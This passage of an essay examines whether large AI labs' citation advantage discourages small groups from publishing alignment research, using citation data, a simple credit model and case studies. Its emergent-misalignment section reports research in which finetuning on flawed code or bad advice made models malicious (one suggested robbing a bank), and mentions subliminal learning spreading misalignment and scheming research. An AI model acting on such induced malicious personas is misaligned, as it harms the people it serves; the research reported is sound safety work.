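The researchers posted their results online and asked for corrections. One commenter thought 200 papers was far too few, pointing out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. Fellows also often list the university where they are studying, so some of the work that makes universities look central may have come from nonprofit programmes. The researchers agreed this was possible and planned to check.

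### Other reasons why the labs get more citations

A strong Matthew effect could explain the labs' lead in citations, but so could more useful papers. Reviewers at the WSDM conference favoured papers from four large companies even after Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality, so some status effect is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the lead it accounts for.

Access is an obvious advantage. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies can see how people use their models, what goes wrong, and what data they used for the final stages of training. A lab can also study a model before releasing it. If a lab publishes evidence that nobody else could have collected, including small groups that are equally good at research, other researchers have a good reason to cite it.

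Some papers get cited because they introduced tools or models that people use. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning library. Anyone who builds a model with PyTorch may cite the paper that introduced it. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that researchers used Meta's Llama models more often than any others in their papers. This may help explain why Meta's papers averaged 196 citations in Strauss and colleagues' data.

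Alignment methods can be tools as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Many people who cite such work are probably trying to build a better product and have little interest in safety. Their citations still credit a useful contribution, but a small group working on a problem without commercial uses can't expect as many, however good its work is.

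Topic can also affect citations, because a paper in a crowded area has more potential readers and more later papers that might cite it. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Only one was about deliberately building misaligned models to study, and none was about interactions between several AI systems. Strauss and colleagues adjusted for broad topic in one test and found that companies were still more likely to produce the most-cited 1 percent of papers. But their categories are wide. "Alignment", for example, covers both a popular training method and a niche study of deception.

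Labs may also be more selective about what they publish. Suppose a lab and a small group each write ten papers that would earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 citations. The small group publishes all of them and averages 55. The lab publishes only the best five and averages 80, although its research is no better. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself, including competition, national security, and not wanting the work of writing a paper. Average citations will overstate the quality of labs' research if labs drop their least interesting results for these reasons, and understate it if they hold back their most valuable ones.

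Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies also benefit from hiring strong students and faculty who bring established citation networks. Some of these people are cited more because they do better work and some because they were already well known, so hiring them probably brings in both merit and status.

### How much computing power explains

Computing power is the advantage people mention most often, and the one researchers have measured best. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They looked for the number and type of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and calculated the top speed of the largest set-up in each paper.

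Computing power was far more concentrated than credit. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful set-ups had 84 to 90 percent of the total computing power but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Among papers of the same year and topic, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points higher.

Judging by these results, hardware explains only a small part of the gap between companies and universities, which is more than three to one in the averages of Strauss and colleagues. Papers with authors in industry reported about 85 percent more computing power than other papers, after adjusting for year, topic and conference. If a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 3.5 points, an 85 percent increase would go with a gain of a little under one point. In raw citations, which give more weight to the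 few papers that become very popular, a tenfold increase went with 61 percent more, so an 85 percent increase would go with roughly 14 percent more.

This estimate is probably too low for the large labs. Chen and colleagues studied ordinary conference papers, and even in 2025 only about 12 percent of those that gave a number used more than eight GPUs. A company that trains a leading model uses far more, and may publish the results on its own website. The hardware data are also incomplete, because only 38.5 percent of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and a paper that used a company's model over the internet might report none.

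Even the GPU counts published in papers are often wrong. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and could compare their answers with the published figures for 140 papers. The authors had used more GPUs than reported in 46 percent of cases and fewer in 15 percent. Random errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so computing power may matter more than Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

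Hao and colleagues also found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited papers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small effect that Chen and colleagues found. Institutions with more computing power also tend to have money, well-known staff and famous names, and Hao and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these from the effect of computing power. Computing power can also determine whether a project happens at all, and comparing finished papers misses the projects that small groups gave up on because they couldn't afford them.

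### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To measure the status effect, we'd need to compare papers that differ as little as possible except in whose name is on them. Chen and colleagues' method is a good starting point. They compared papers from the same year and conference, and adjusted for topic, number of authors and number of organisations. In a stricter version, they also adjusted for earlier citations to the authors and their institutions. A study of the labs should also compare tools with tools and experiments with experiments, and separate papers that needed a lab's private models or data from those that anyone could have written.

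However, adjusting for earlier citations can remove part of the effect we are trying to measure, because fame may have helped produce those citations.

Multiple discoveries are one way around this. When a lab and a small group publish the same result within a few weeks, we can compare how often each paper is cited, as Merton proposed in 1968. Preprints make this easier because they carry exact dates. But the two papers are rarely identical, and if the lab tested the idea on a larger model, readers have a good reason to prefer its paper.

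Another option is to follow researchers who move, much as Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists who received the Hughes appointment. When someone joins Anthropic from a small nonprofit, we can check whether their earlier papers start to gain citations faster than similar papers by people who stayed. The count should exclude citations by the researcher's new colleagues, who may simply have got to know the work. Labs presumably also hire people whose recent papers look promising, so some of the gain could still reflect merit.

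An experiment like the one by Huber and colleagues would deal with that problem. Alignment researchers could be shown the same unpublished summary under the name of a large lab, a little-known nonprofit or no name at all, then asked whether they would read the full paper and how much they trust the result. People may not do what they say they would, so it would be better to offer a link to the paper and record who opens it.

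## The case that large labs discourage small groups from publishing alignment work

Small groups can't wait for the results of such experiments before deciding what to publish. They act on the credit they expect, and a group that expects very little may not bother. Discouragement is the supposed effect by which concentrated credit leads small groups to do or publish less work than they otherwise would. The argument that it happens in alignment research goes like this:

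1. Large labs get most of the attention that readers give to alignment research.
2. Small groups therefore expect little credit for their own papers.
3. They also expect a lab to publish the same finding first, or at about the same time.
4. So they write up less of what they find, choose other topics or go to work for a lab.

There is good evidence that the labs lead in citations, at least over the six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied. Claims about what small groups expect are mostly inferred from that lead and from experiments in other fields, where reviewers were harsher on unknown authors. People have certainly moved to the labs, and some researchers outside them reportedly feel less relevant, but hardly any of these accounts mention credit.

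### Why small groups might expect little credit

Alignment researchers often reach readers without going through a journal or conference. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article based on interviews with researchers, machine-learning papers usually appear first as preprints, and some alignment researchers publish mainly on the online forum LessWrong. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Researchers therefore have less reason to submit to conferences if their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

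This probably hurts unknown authors more than famous ones, because readers of a preprint or online post see the names that double-blind review would have hidden. If readers choose papers by name, a small group's paper may never get the careful reading that a referee would have had to give it. However, none of Transformer's interviewees made this argument. Posting online also lets small groups reach readers without a referee's approval.

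Personal acquaintance matters too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that dealing with someone familiar was much easier than vetting a stranger. Preferring familiar people is a sensible way to save time, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. It doesn't necessarily favour the labs, because a well-connected small group may be better known in the field than most of a lab's employees.

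### Why a lab might publish first

The labs' own researchers have models months ahead of the public ones, as Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They cite an OpenAI figure that, for its median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Small groups can use agents too, so the labs' advantage in speed is smaller than this suggests. But some of the behaviour that alignment researchers most want to study appears only in very capable models, and a group that has to wait for a model's release may start after the lab's staff have finished.

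Labs also publish some findings late or not at all, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether their results are new. People in the field have complained about this online. A group that hoped to tell the labs something they didn't know may see little point in writing it up, even though it loses no credit to a lab that never publishes the same finding.

Transformer reports that machine-learning researchers post preprints partly to reduce their odds of being scooped. The rival they fear could be anyone, not necessarily a large lab, and they respond to the fear by publishing sooner.

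### A simple model of the decision to publish

Suppose a small group has finished a piece of research and is deciding whether to write it up. Let *V* be the credit it would get as the sole discoverer, *q* the chance that a lab publishes the same finding, and *s* the share of the credit that the group keeps if a lab does. Then:

expected credit = *V* × [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*]

If a lab publishes the finding, which happens with probability *q*, the group gets only *s* × *V*; otherwise it gets all of *V*. A group that cares only about credit should write up the work if the expected credit is greater than the effort of writing, measured in the same units.

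The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any data. They assume that *V* is 100 and that writing the paper costs 40.

| Chance that a lab publishes the same finding (*q*) | Share of credit the group then keeps (*s*) | Expected credit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 55 | Publish |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 28 | Don't publish |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | Publish |

With these values of *V* and the cost, the group publishes whenever *q* × (1 − *s*) is less than 0.6. It is therefore discouraged only when overlap is likely and a lab's paper would take most of its credit. If the chance of overlap is below 60 percent, the group should publish even if a lab's paper would leave it with no credit. If it would keep more than 40 percent of the credit, it should publish even if a lab is certain to have the same finding.

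A small group can lose credit to any rival that publishes first, so the loss isn't necessarily a Matthew effect. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a rival reaches the same finding, and that the group would then keep half the credit if the rival were equally obscure but only a tenth if it were a large lab. The group should publish in the first case, where it expects 60 percent of the full credit, but not in the second, where it expects 28 percent. Here the lab's fame discourages the group from publishing. If the group would keep only a tenth against any rival, the race to publish discourages it, and making the labs less famous wouldn't help. Researchers have measured how much credit scientists in other fields lose when they are scooped, but there is no good estimate of how often labs and small groups in alignment reach the same findings.

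A status effect can also reduce *V* itself. Suppose readers give an unknown group only 50 units of credit for a finding that nobody else has. The group should still publish when it has no rivals, because 50 is more than 40. But if it would keep only a tenth of that credit after a lab published, a 23 percent chance of overlap is enough to discourage it from publishing. Small groups that already get too little credit are therefore much easier to discourage.

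Once the research is done, a group only has to weigh the work of writing it up, but before it starts, it also has to count the work of the research. If that adds 30, the total is 70, and the group shouldn't start even in the first row of the table, where it expects 55. Discouragement is therefore more likely to stop projects from starting than to keep finished work from being published, and projects that never start are very hard to count.

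If the group could also post a short summary online at a cost of 10 instead of 40 and get the same credit, it should do so in all three rows. A summary would probably earn less credit, but even at half the credit the expected values are 27.5, 14 and 30, all above 10. Small groups might therefore respond to the labs by writing fewer full papers and more blog posts, in which case counting papers alone would exaggerate how much publishing they had given up.

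### What researchers say about working outside the labs

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. For some, Krueger said, lacking access "feels like the work you're doing is less relevant".

This is real testimony of discouragement, but Krueger was describing how other people feel, and they are discouraged because they lack access to models. Credit may play an indirect role if readers ignore results from older or smaller models. But if those results are less useful, readers who ignore them aren't misjudging anyone. The belief that lab employees have much better access may also be partly mistaken, since some of them told Transformer that they have little more than academics do.

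Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in traditional machine-learning venues, and listed their three usual reasons in a 2023 LessWrong post. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons is about a lab getting the credit or publishing first. Taken at face value, they are evidence against the claim that large labs discourage small groups from publishing, though people may be reluctant to admit that they care about credit, and "nobody wants to" could cover many motives.

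Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, suggested another reason. Someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. This too would reduce the number of papers from small groups, even if readers shared credit fairly.

The best evidence that researchers drop projects they don't expect to publish comes from inside a lab. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should spend so much time on the work. They were making the same calculation as researchers in the model, but the obstacle was their employer instead of a rival. This suggests that alignment researchers do think this way, though it doesn't show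 that small groups expect so little credit that they decide the work isn't worth the time.

### Researchers who move to the labs

Researchers who can't compete with the labs can join one. Chandar and Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, write that friends and colleagues have left academic posts there and elsewhere for AI labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a move from the nonprofit side of the field. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, and had led a team there that studied the risks from advanced AI. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

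By early 2026, some people in the field thought that Anthropic employed more than half of all AI safety talent, weighting researchers by skill. They thought its share had been the largest of any organisation in 2024, but less than half. These are impressions, and the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that 30 of 100 safety researchers work at Anthropic, and that each counts as three ordinary researchers. Anthropic then has 90 of the 160 units of talent, or 56 percent. If we judge people's skill partly by where they work, the estimate also includes a Matthew effect, because the same person counts for more if they work at Anthropic.

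Others objected at the time that many safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Relations have also worsened since then. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between Anthropic, now a public company worth a trillion dollars, and the safety movement that helped create it.

Some people have left the labs for smaller organisations. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton's main complaint was that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety. One resignation is weak evidence of how researchers are moving overall, but it shows that a researcher with a lab's name and resources may still prefer to work outside.

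None of these cases shows that people joined a lab because they couldn't get credit elsewhere. Pay is a simpler explanation for many. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD student earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Some jobs also exist only at the labs, because nobody else can decide how Claude is trained. Moving to a lab may even make publishing harder, given what the former OpenAI employee said about the review process.

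### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

A recent dispute in biology shows what can happen when a small group and a lab seem to have the same finding. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI agents had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and part of it looks like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

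Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In the system that Anthropic announced, a reverse transcriptase sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

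Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively while finishing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding" as Anthropic's (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). His private Claude account contained dissertation drafts, along with his work on enzyme systems of this kind. He says he described the system in 2022 (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*).

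According to the headline of that Spanish article, Mestre suspects that AI stole his ideas, which is a stronger claim than he made to CNN. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied his work, and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on human guidance and earlier research much more than Anthropic's account implied.

Anthropic gave its side in a New York Times report, which the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues add that the agents' session records show Claude spotting the unusual repeats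 by examining the DNA directly.

Outside scientists disagreed about how much of the work the agents had done. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered. Recul notes that outsiders cannot compare the two findings while Mestre's work remains unpublished.

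If both accounts are true, this was a multiple discovery by very unequal parties. Mestre was a doctoral researcher with an unpublished dissertation, while the lab could run 950 agents at once and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the result publicly. The press reported Mestre's claim, so he got some recognition, but mostly as a party to a dispute.

The case is weaker evidence of a Matthew effect than it looks. Scientists usually give credit to whoever publishes first, and Mestre hadn't published. An obscure laboratory that announced the same system in September would also have had a strong claim to credit. Small groups may well benefit from posting a preprint early. If Mestre had done so in 2022, the date would have settled who described the system first, and Anthropic would have had to cite him.

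The dispute does show another way labs might discourage small groups. Mestre was using his rival's tool, Claude, and he now says he'll stop using it and recommends that others look for alternatives. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had contributed to a major result by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had investigated and ruled this out.

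Such suspicions, even if wrong, can change what researchers do. A small alignment group that worries about showing its ideas to a lab may give up the best available AI tools, which would slow it down and make it more likely that a lab publishes first. Avoiding a lab's model is especially hard for alignment researchers, because the model is often what they want to study.

### What the field would lose

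If small groups stopped publishing findings that the labs were likely to publish too, the field would lose many of its replications. Suppose two teams study the same question independently, and each has a one in ten chance of reaching a false result. The chance that both get it wrong is one in a hundred. In the second row of the table, a lab publishes the same finding four times out of five. In all of those cases, a second paper would give readers useful confirmation, but the group has little reason to write it.

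Outside checks are especially valuable when the labs are studying their own products. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outsiders struggle to check the companies' safety claims because they can't see the private data. Even universities that work with a company often need its approval to publish, according to Strauss and colleagues. Groups without access to that data can still test released models. If they stopped, the public would depend even more on what the companies say about themselves.

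Small groups aren't automatically independent, though. Transformer describes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit set of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into their results, as some researchers who taught language to apes did fifty years ago. Many nonprofit groups belong to the same social circle as the labs' safety staff and depend on a few donors with similar views. A second paper from one of these groups may repeat the first team's mistake, which would make the chance that both are wrong much higher than one in a hundred.

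The effect on unfashionable approaches is harder to predict. In the model, a group can avoid discouragement by choosing a topic where labs are unlikely to have the same findings. If many groups did this, they would spread out and try ideas the labs had neglected, which would be good for the field.

The testimony suggests that many newcomers do the opposite. Mechanistic interpretability, a favourite subject at Anthropic, attracted a surge of new researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, gave more ordinary reasons in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Whatever their reasons, small groups that crowd into a lab's favourite topic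 are more likely to overlap with the lab's work, so they have the most to fear from the labs.

Research on how people use AI seems most at risk of neglect. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. If academics dropped their research on ethics and bias to follow the labs' interests, or joined the labs, hardly anyone would be left to do it.

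## The case that small groups are not discouraged

Alignment research from outside the large labs has grown greatly at the leading conferences. If those labs were driving everyone else away, this output should have fallen or grown slowly. The count of safety papers that ranked MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind by number of papers led also gives yearly totals for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
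|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences' growth explains little of the increase. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

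Most of the growth came from outside the established safety organisations. The researchers who made the count searched the papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, including the large labs. They found a connection in five papers from 2019 and 150 from 2026, while the number of papers without one rose from four to 804. The 2026 figures cover only the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve.

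Not all of those 804 papers come from small groups. Some are probably from companies that weren't on the list, and others from famous computer science departments that get noticed easily. Correcting for the connections that the search missed would probably reclassify fewer than 20 papers.

It's also unclear how many of the authors were ever at risk of discouragement. Across all years, the largest topics were interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457), followed by two kinds of research on attacking models and making them resist attack. Many of these authors may be ordinary machine-learning researchers who would have written something similar whatever the labs did. Only nine papers were about control, or keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to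 study them. Nonprofits work on both subjects but often post their results online, so the low numbers aren't evidence that anyone gave up.

We also can't infer from growth how many papers would have been published without the labs. If discouragement had prevented one paper in five, about 1,250 would otherwise have appeared in 2026, and the actual 999 would still look like a boom. The totals are evidence against the idea that labs have stopped other people from publishing, but they are compatible with a fairly large loss.

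People are keen to enter the field. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and MATS made about 120 offers. Some applicants presumably hope to work at a large lab, so these figures are better evidence of interest in alignment research generally than of interest in working in a small group.

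### How labs may help small groups

Labs can make a subject popular, which gives everyone who works on it more potential readers. Krueger told Transformer that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students for it. The labs' products are probably a large part of the reason for the change, since it is easier to take the risks of advanced AI seriously after using a capable model.

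In the model of the decision to publish, a group facing an 80 percent chance of overlap expected 28 units of credit and needed 40. If the subject's popularity raised the available credit by half, the group would expect 42 and should publish. But popular subjects also attract rivals, and if the chance of overlap rose to 90 percent, the expected credit would fall to 28.5.

Labs also supply the models and tools that small groups use. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which MATS values at $120,000 on its *Financial Transparency* page. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed a way to trace some of the steps a model takes towards an answer. They released the tools publicly, so outsiders can now use them to test their own ideas about how supported models work.

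The fellowship gives newcomers four months of mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from it. Before the first cohort began, Anthropic said it wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. First authorship matters for credit because it puts the junior person's name in the most visible place.

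Researchers in the programme discovered subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, but only if both models started from the same base model.

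MATS does something similar on a larger scale, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and many smaller organisations. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, and that about a tenth of its alumni have helped found AI safety start-ups. One of these start-ups is Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, so a programme that relies partly on lab mentors helped create a new small group.

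The drawback of this help is that fellows work on Anthropic's priorities, because they choose from projects that the company's mentors pitch. Readers may also remember the results as Anthropic's. The co-authorship data in *What holds AI safety together?* suggest that the labs do most of their prominent research with their own staff, so fellowships seem to be the exception.

The prospect of a job gives small groups another reason to publish, because a good paper can show a lab what its author can do. Over 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows went on to join the company full time. MATS found that its score for applicants' publication records was the strongest single predictor of whether fellows in two recent cohorts would publish again, so selectors have a reason to look at those records. However, Anthropic says that applicants to its fellowship don't need any published papers. The incentive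 is also an odd one for a small group, since a researcher who succeeds may leave.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, in work led by the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported a strange side effect of further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

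A large lab, OpenAI, took up the finding within months. Its June 2025 paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), credits Betley's team with the discovery in the second sentence of the abstract. The OpenAI team reproduced the result and showed that training on bad advice in eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance, had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The team also produced the effect by rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy.

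They then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and picked out those that became more active after the harmful training. Ten of these strongly controlled the behaviour. The most important seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely corrected the misalignment.

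At the time, few outsiders could have done this part, because it required access to the inner workings of GPT-4o. But outsiders continued to study the subject after the lab's paper appeared. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn studied four models whose weights anyone can download. By adjusting single features, they made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several more follow-up studies, including one that found that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same internal pattern.

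A nonprofit published first and kept the credit for the discovery even after OpenAI, which had far more resources, published its own paper. This is almost the opposite of what the discouragement argument predicts. OpenAI's paper probably brought the original paper more readers, though the explanation that later researchers set out to test is largely OpenAI's.

Truthful AI had outside help. The experiment depended on OpenAI letting customers train GPT-4o further, and the programming data came from an earlier project led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Evans was also well known in the field before 2025 for work on whether language models tell the truth, so an unknown author with the same result might have waited longer for anyone to read it.

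### METR's measurements of task length

METR, the nonprofit that Benton joined, produced one of the best-known charts in AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure of progress that would still work after models had mastered any particular test. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its chance of success falls to half.

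They estimated it by fitting a curve:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how sharply the model's performance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, log *h* − log *t* is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

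The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. But an even chance of success is a low standard for useful work. The task length at which models succeeded 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the curve implies an 80 percent chance of success on a 22-minute task and only a 20 percent chance on one of about nine hours.

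Other researchers responded quickly. Within two months, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) used METR's results to examine whether an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in a task's length. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data, which then covered 228 tasks, and proposed other ways to fit the data. In November, METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

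METR may even have received too much attention, which suggests that readers can over-credit a nonprofit as well as a lab. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* acknowledges the chart's "discourse-shaping power" but argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote the METR paper, as saying that people read too much into the graph.

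Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing that AI be described by the length of human tasks, and mention similar ideas from Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. METR became famous for the idea by doing the measurements, which took more than 2,500 hours of human work. The paper has 26 authors, so METR is small only by comparison with the labs, and few independent researchers could have afforded the project.

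METR is also unusually close to the companies it studies. Transformer reports that its founder and several of its researchers came from leading labs, and one of the 2025 paper's authors had moved to Anthropic by the time the current version appeared. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, and those companies have given it access to models and a significant amount of free use.

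### Motives other than credit

The discouragement argument assumes that researchers care a lot about credit, but many people in this field say they want to prevent a disaster. METR describes its mission as finding and publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Even critics who compared scheming research with the old ape-language studies accepted that most safety researchers are motivated by genuine concern. An organisation's description of its own motives is weak evidence, and people can want both safety and recognition. Still, someone who mainly wants a dangerous flaw fixed has a reason to report it even if a lab will get the credit.

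Concern for safety only partly answers the argument, because it removes the discouragement caused by the labs' fame but only some of that caused by overlapping work. A researcher who doesn't care about credit still has to ask whether the paper would make any difference. If there is an 80 percent chance that a lab will publish the same finding, the small group's paper has a 20 percent chance of being the only source. Otherwise, it adds a useful check and perhaps an earlier warning. A group might reasonably decide to work on something the labs are likely to miss.

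### Other reasons for not publishing

Small groups may also have reasons for not publishing that are unrelated to the labs. The three reasons mentioned earlier, such as not knowing how to write machine-learning papers, come from Krueger's post *Publish or perish* (not the statistical analysis with the same title). Krueger called the post a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it describes some people's attitudes but can't show how common each reason is.

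Several people who replied thought the decision was a sensible use of time. One of them, who worked on neuroscience and alignment, had published no peer-reviewed papers on the subject in two years. This person had spent the time contacting neuroscientists directly, and felt sure that more of them knew the work as a result. The same person guessed that getting results into machine-learning conferences could cut some people's research output by half or more. Conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

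Krueger suspected that, beyond the stated reasons, researchers avoid publishing properly because it protects them from competition. Anyone who wants to work in their area has to come and talk to them, and nobody more skilled turns up to make their work obsolete. Krueger didn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. One reply pointed out that anybody can read a forum post, and another that an author who only posts online risks having ideas stolen and getting fewer citations. If Krueger is right, though, some small groups avoid publishing because it would attract rivals, and a large lab would be the most worrying rival. Fear of the labs could then be one cause of the habit, though nobody in the exchange mentioned the labs as a reason.

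The timing suggests that the large labs' prominence isn't the main obstacle. The conversations took place in 2022, when the labs drew much less attention than they do now. Another reader later wrote that the community had moved significantly towards clear writing and academic publication over the following two years. That is only one person's impression, but it fits the rise in conference papers. The labs became much more prominent over the same period, so if their prominence were the main obstacle, small groups should have moved the other way.

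### Whether the successes are typical

Truthful AI and METR are easy to find because they succeeded. Someone looking only at them can't tell whether they were the only two to become famous out of three small groups with findings as important as emergent misalignment, or out of a hundred. A small group's prospects would be excellent in the first case and terrible in the second.

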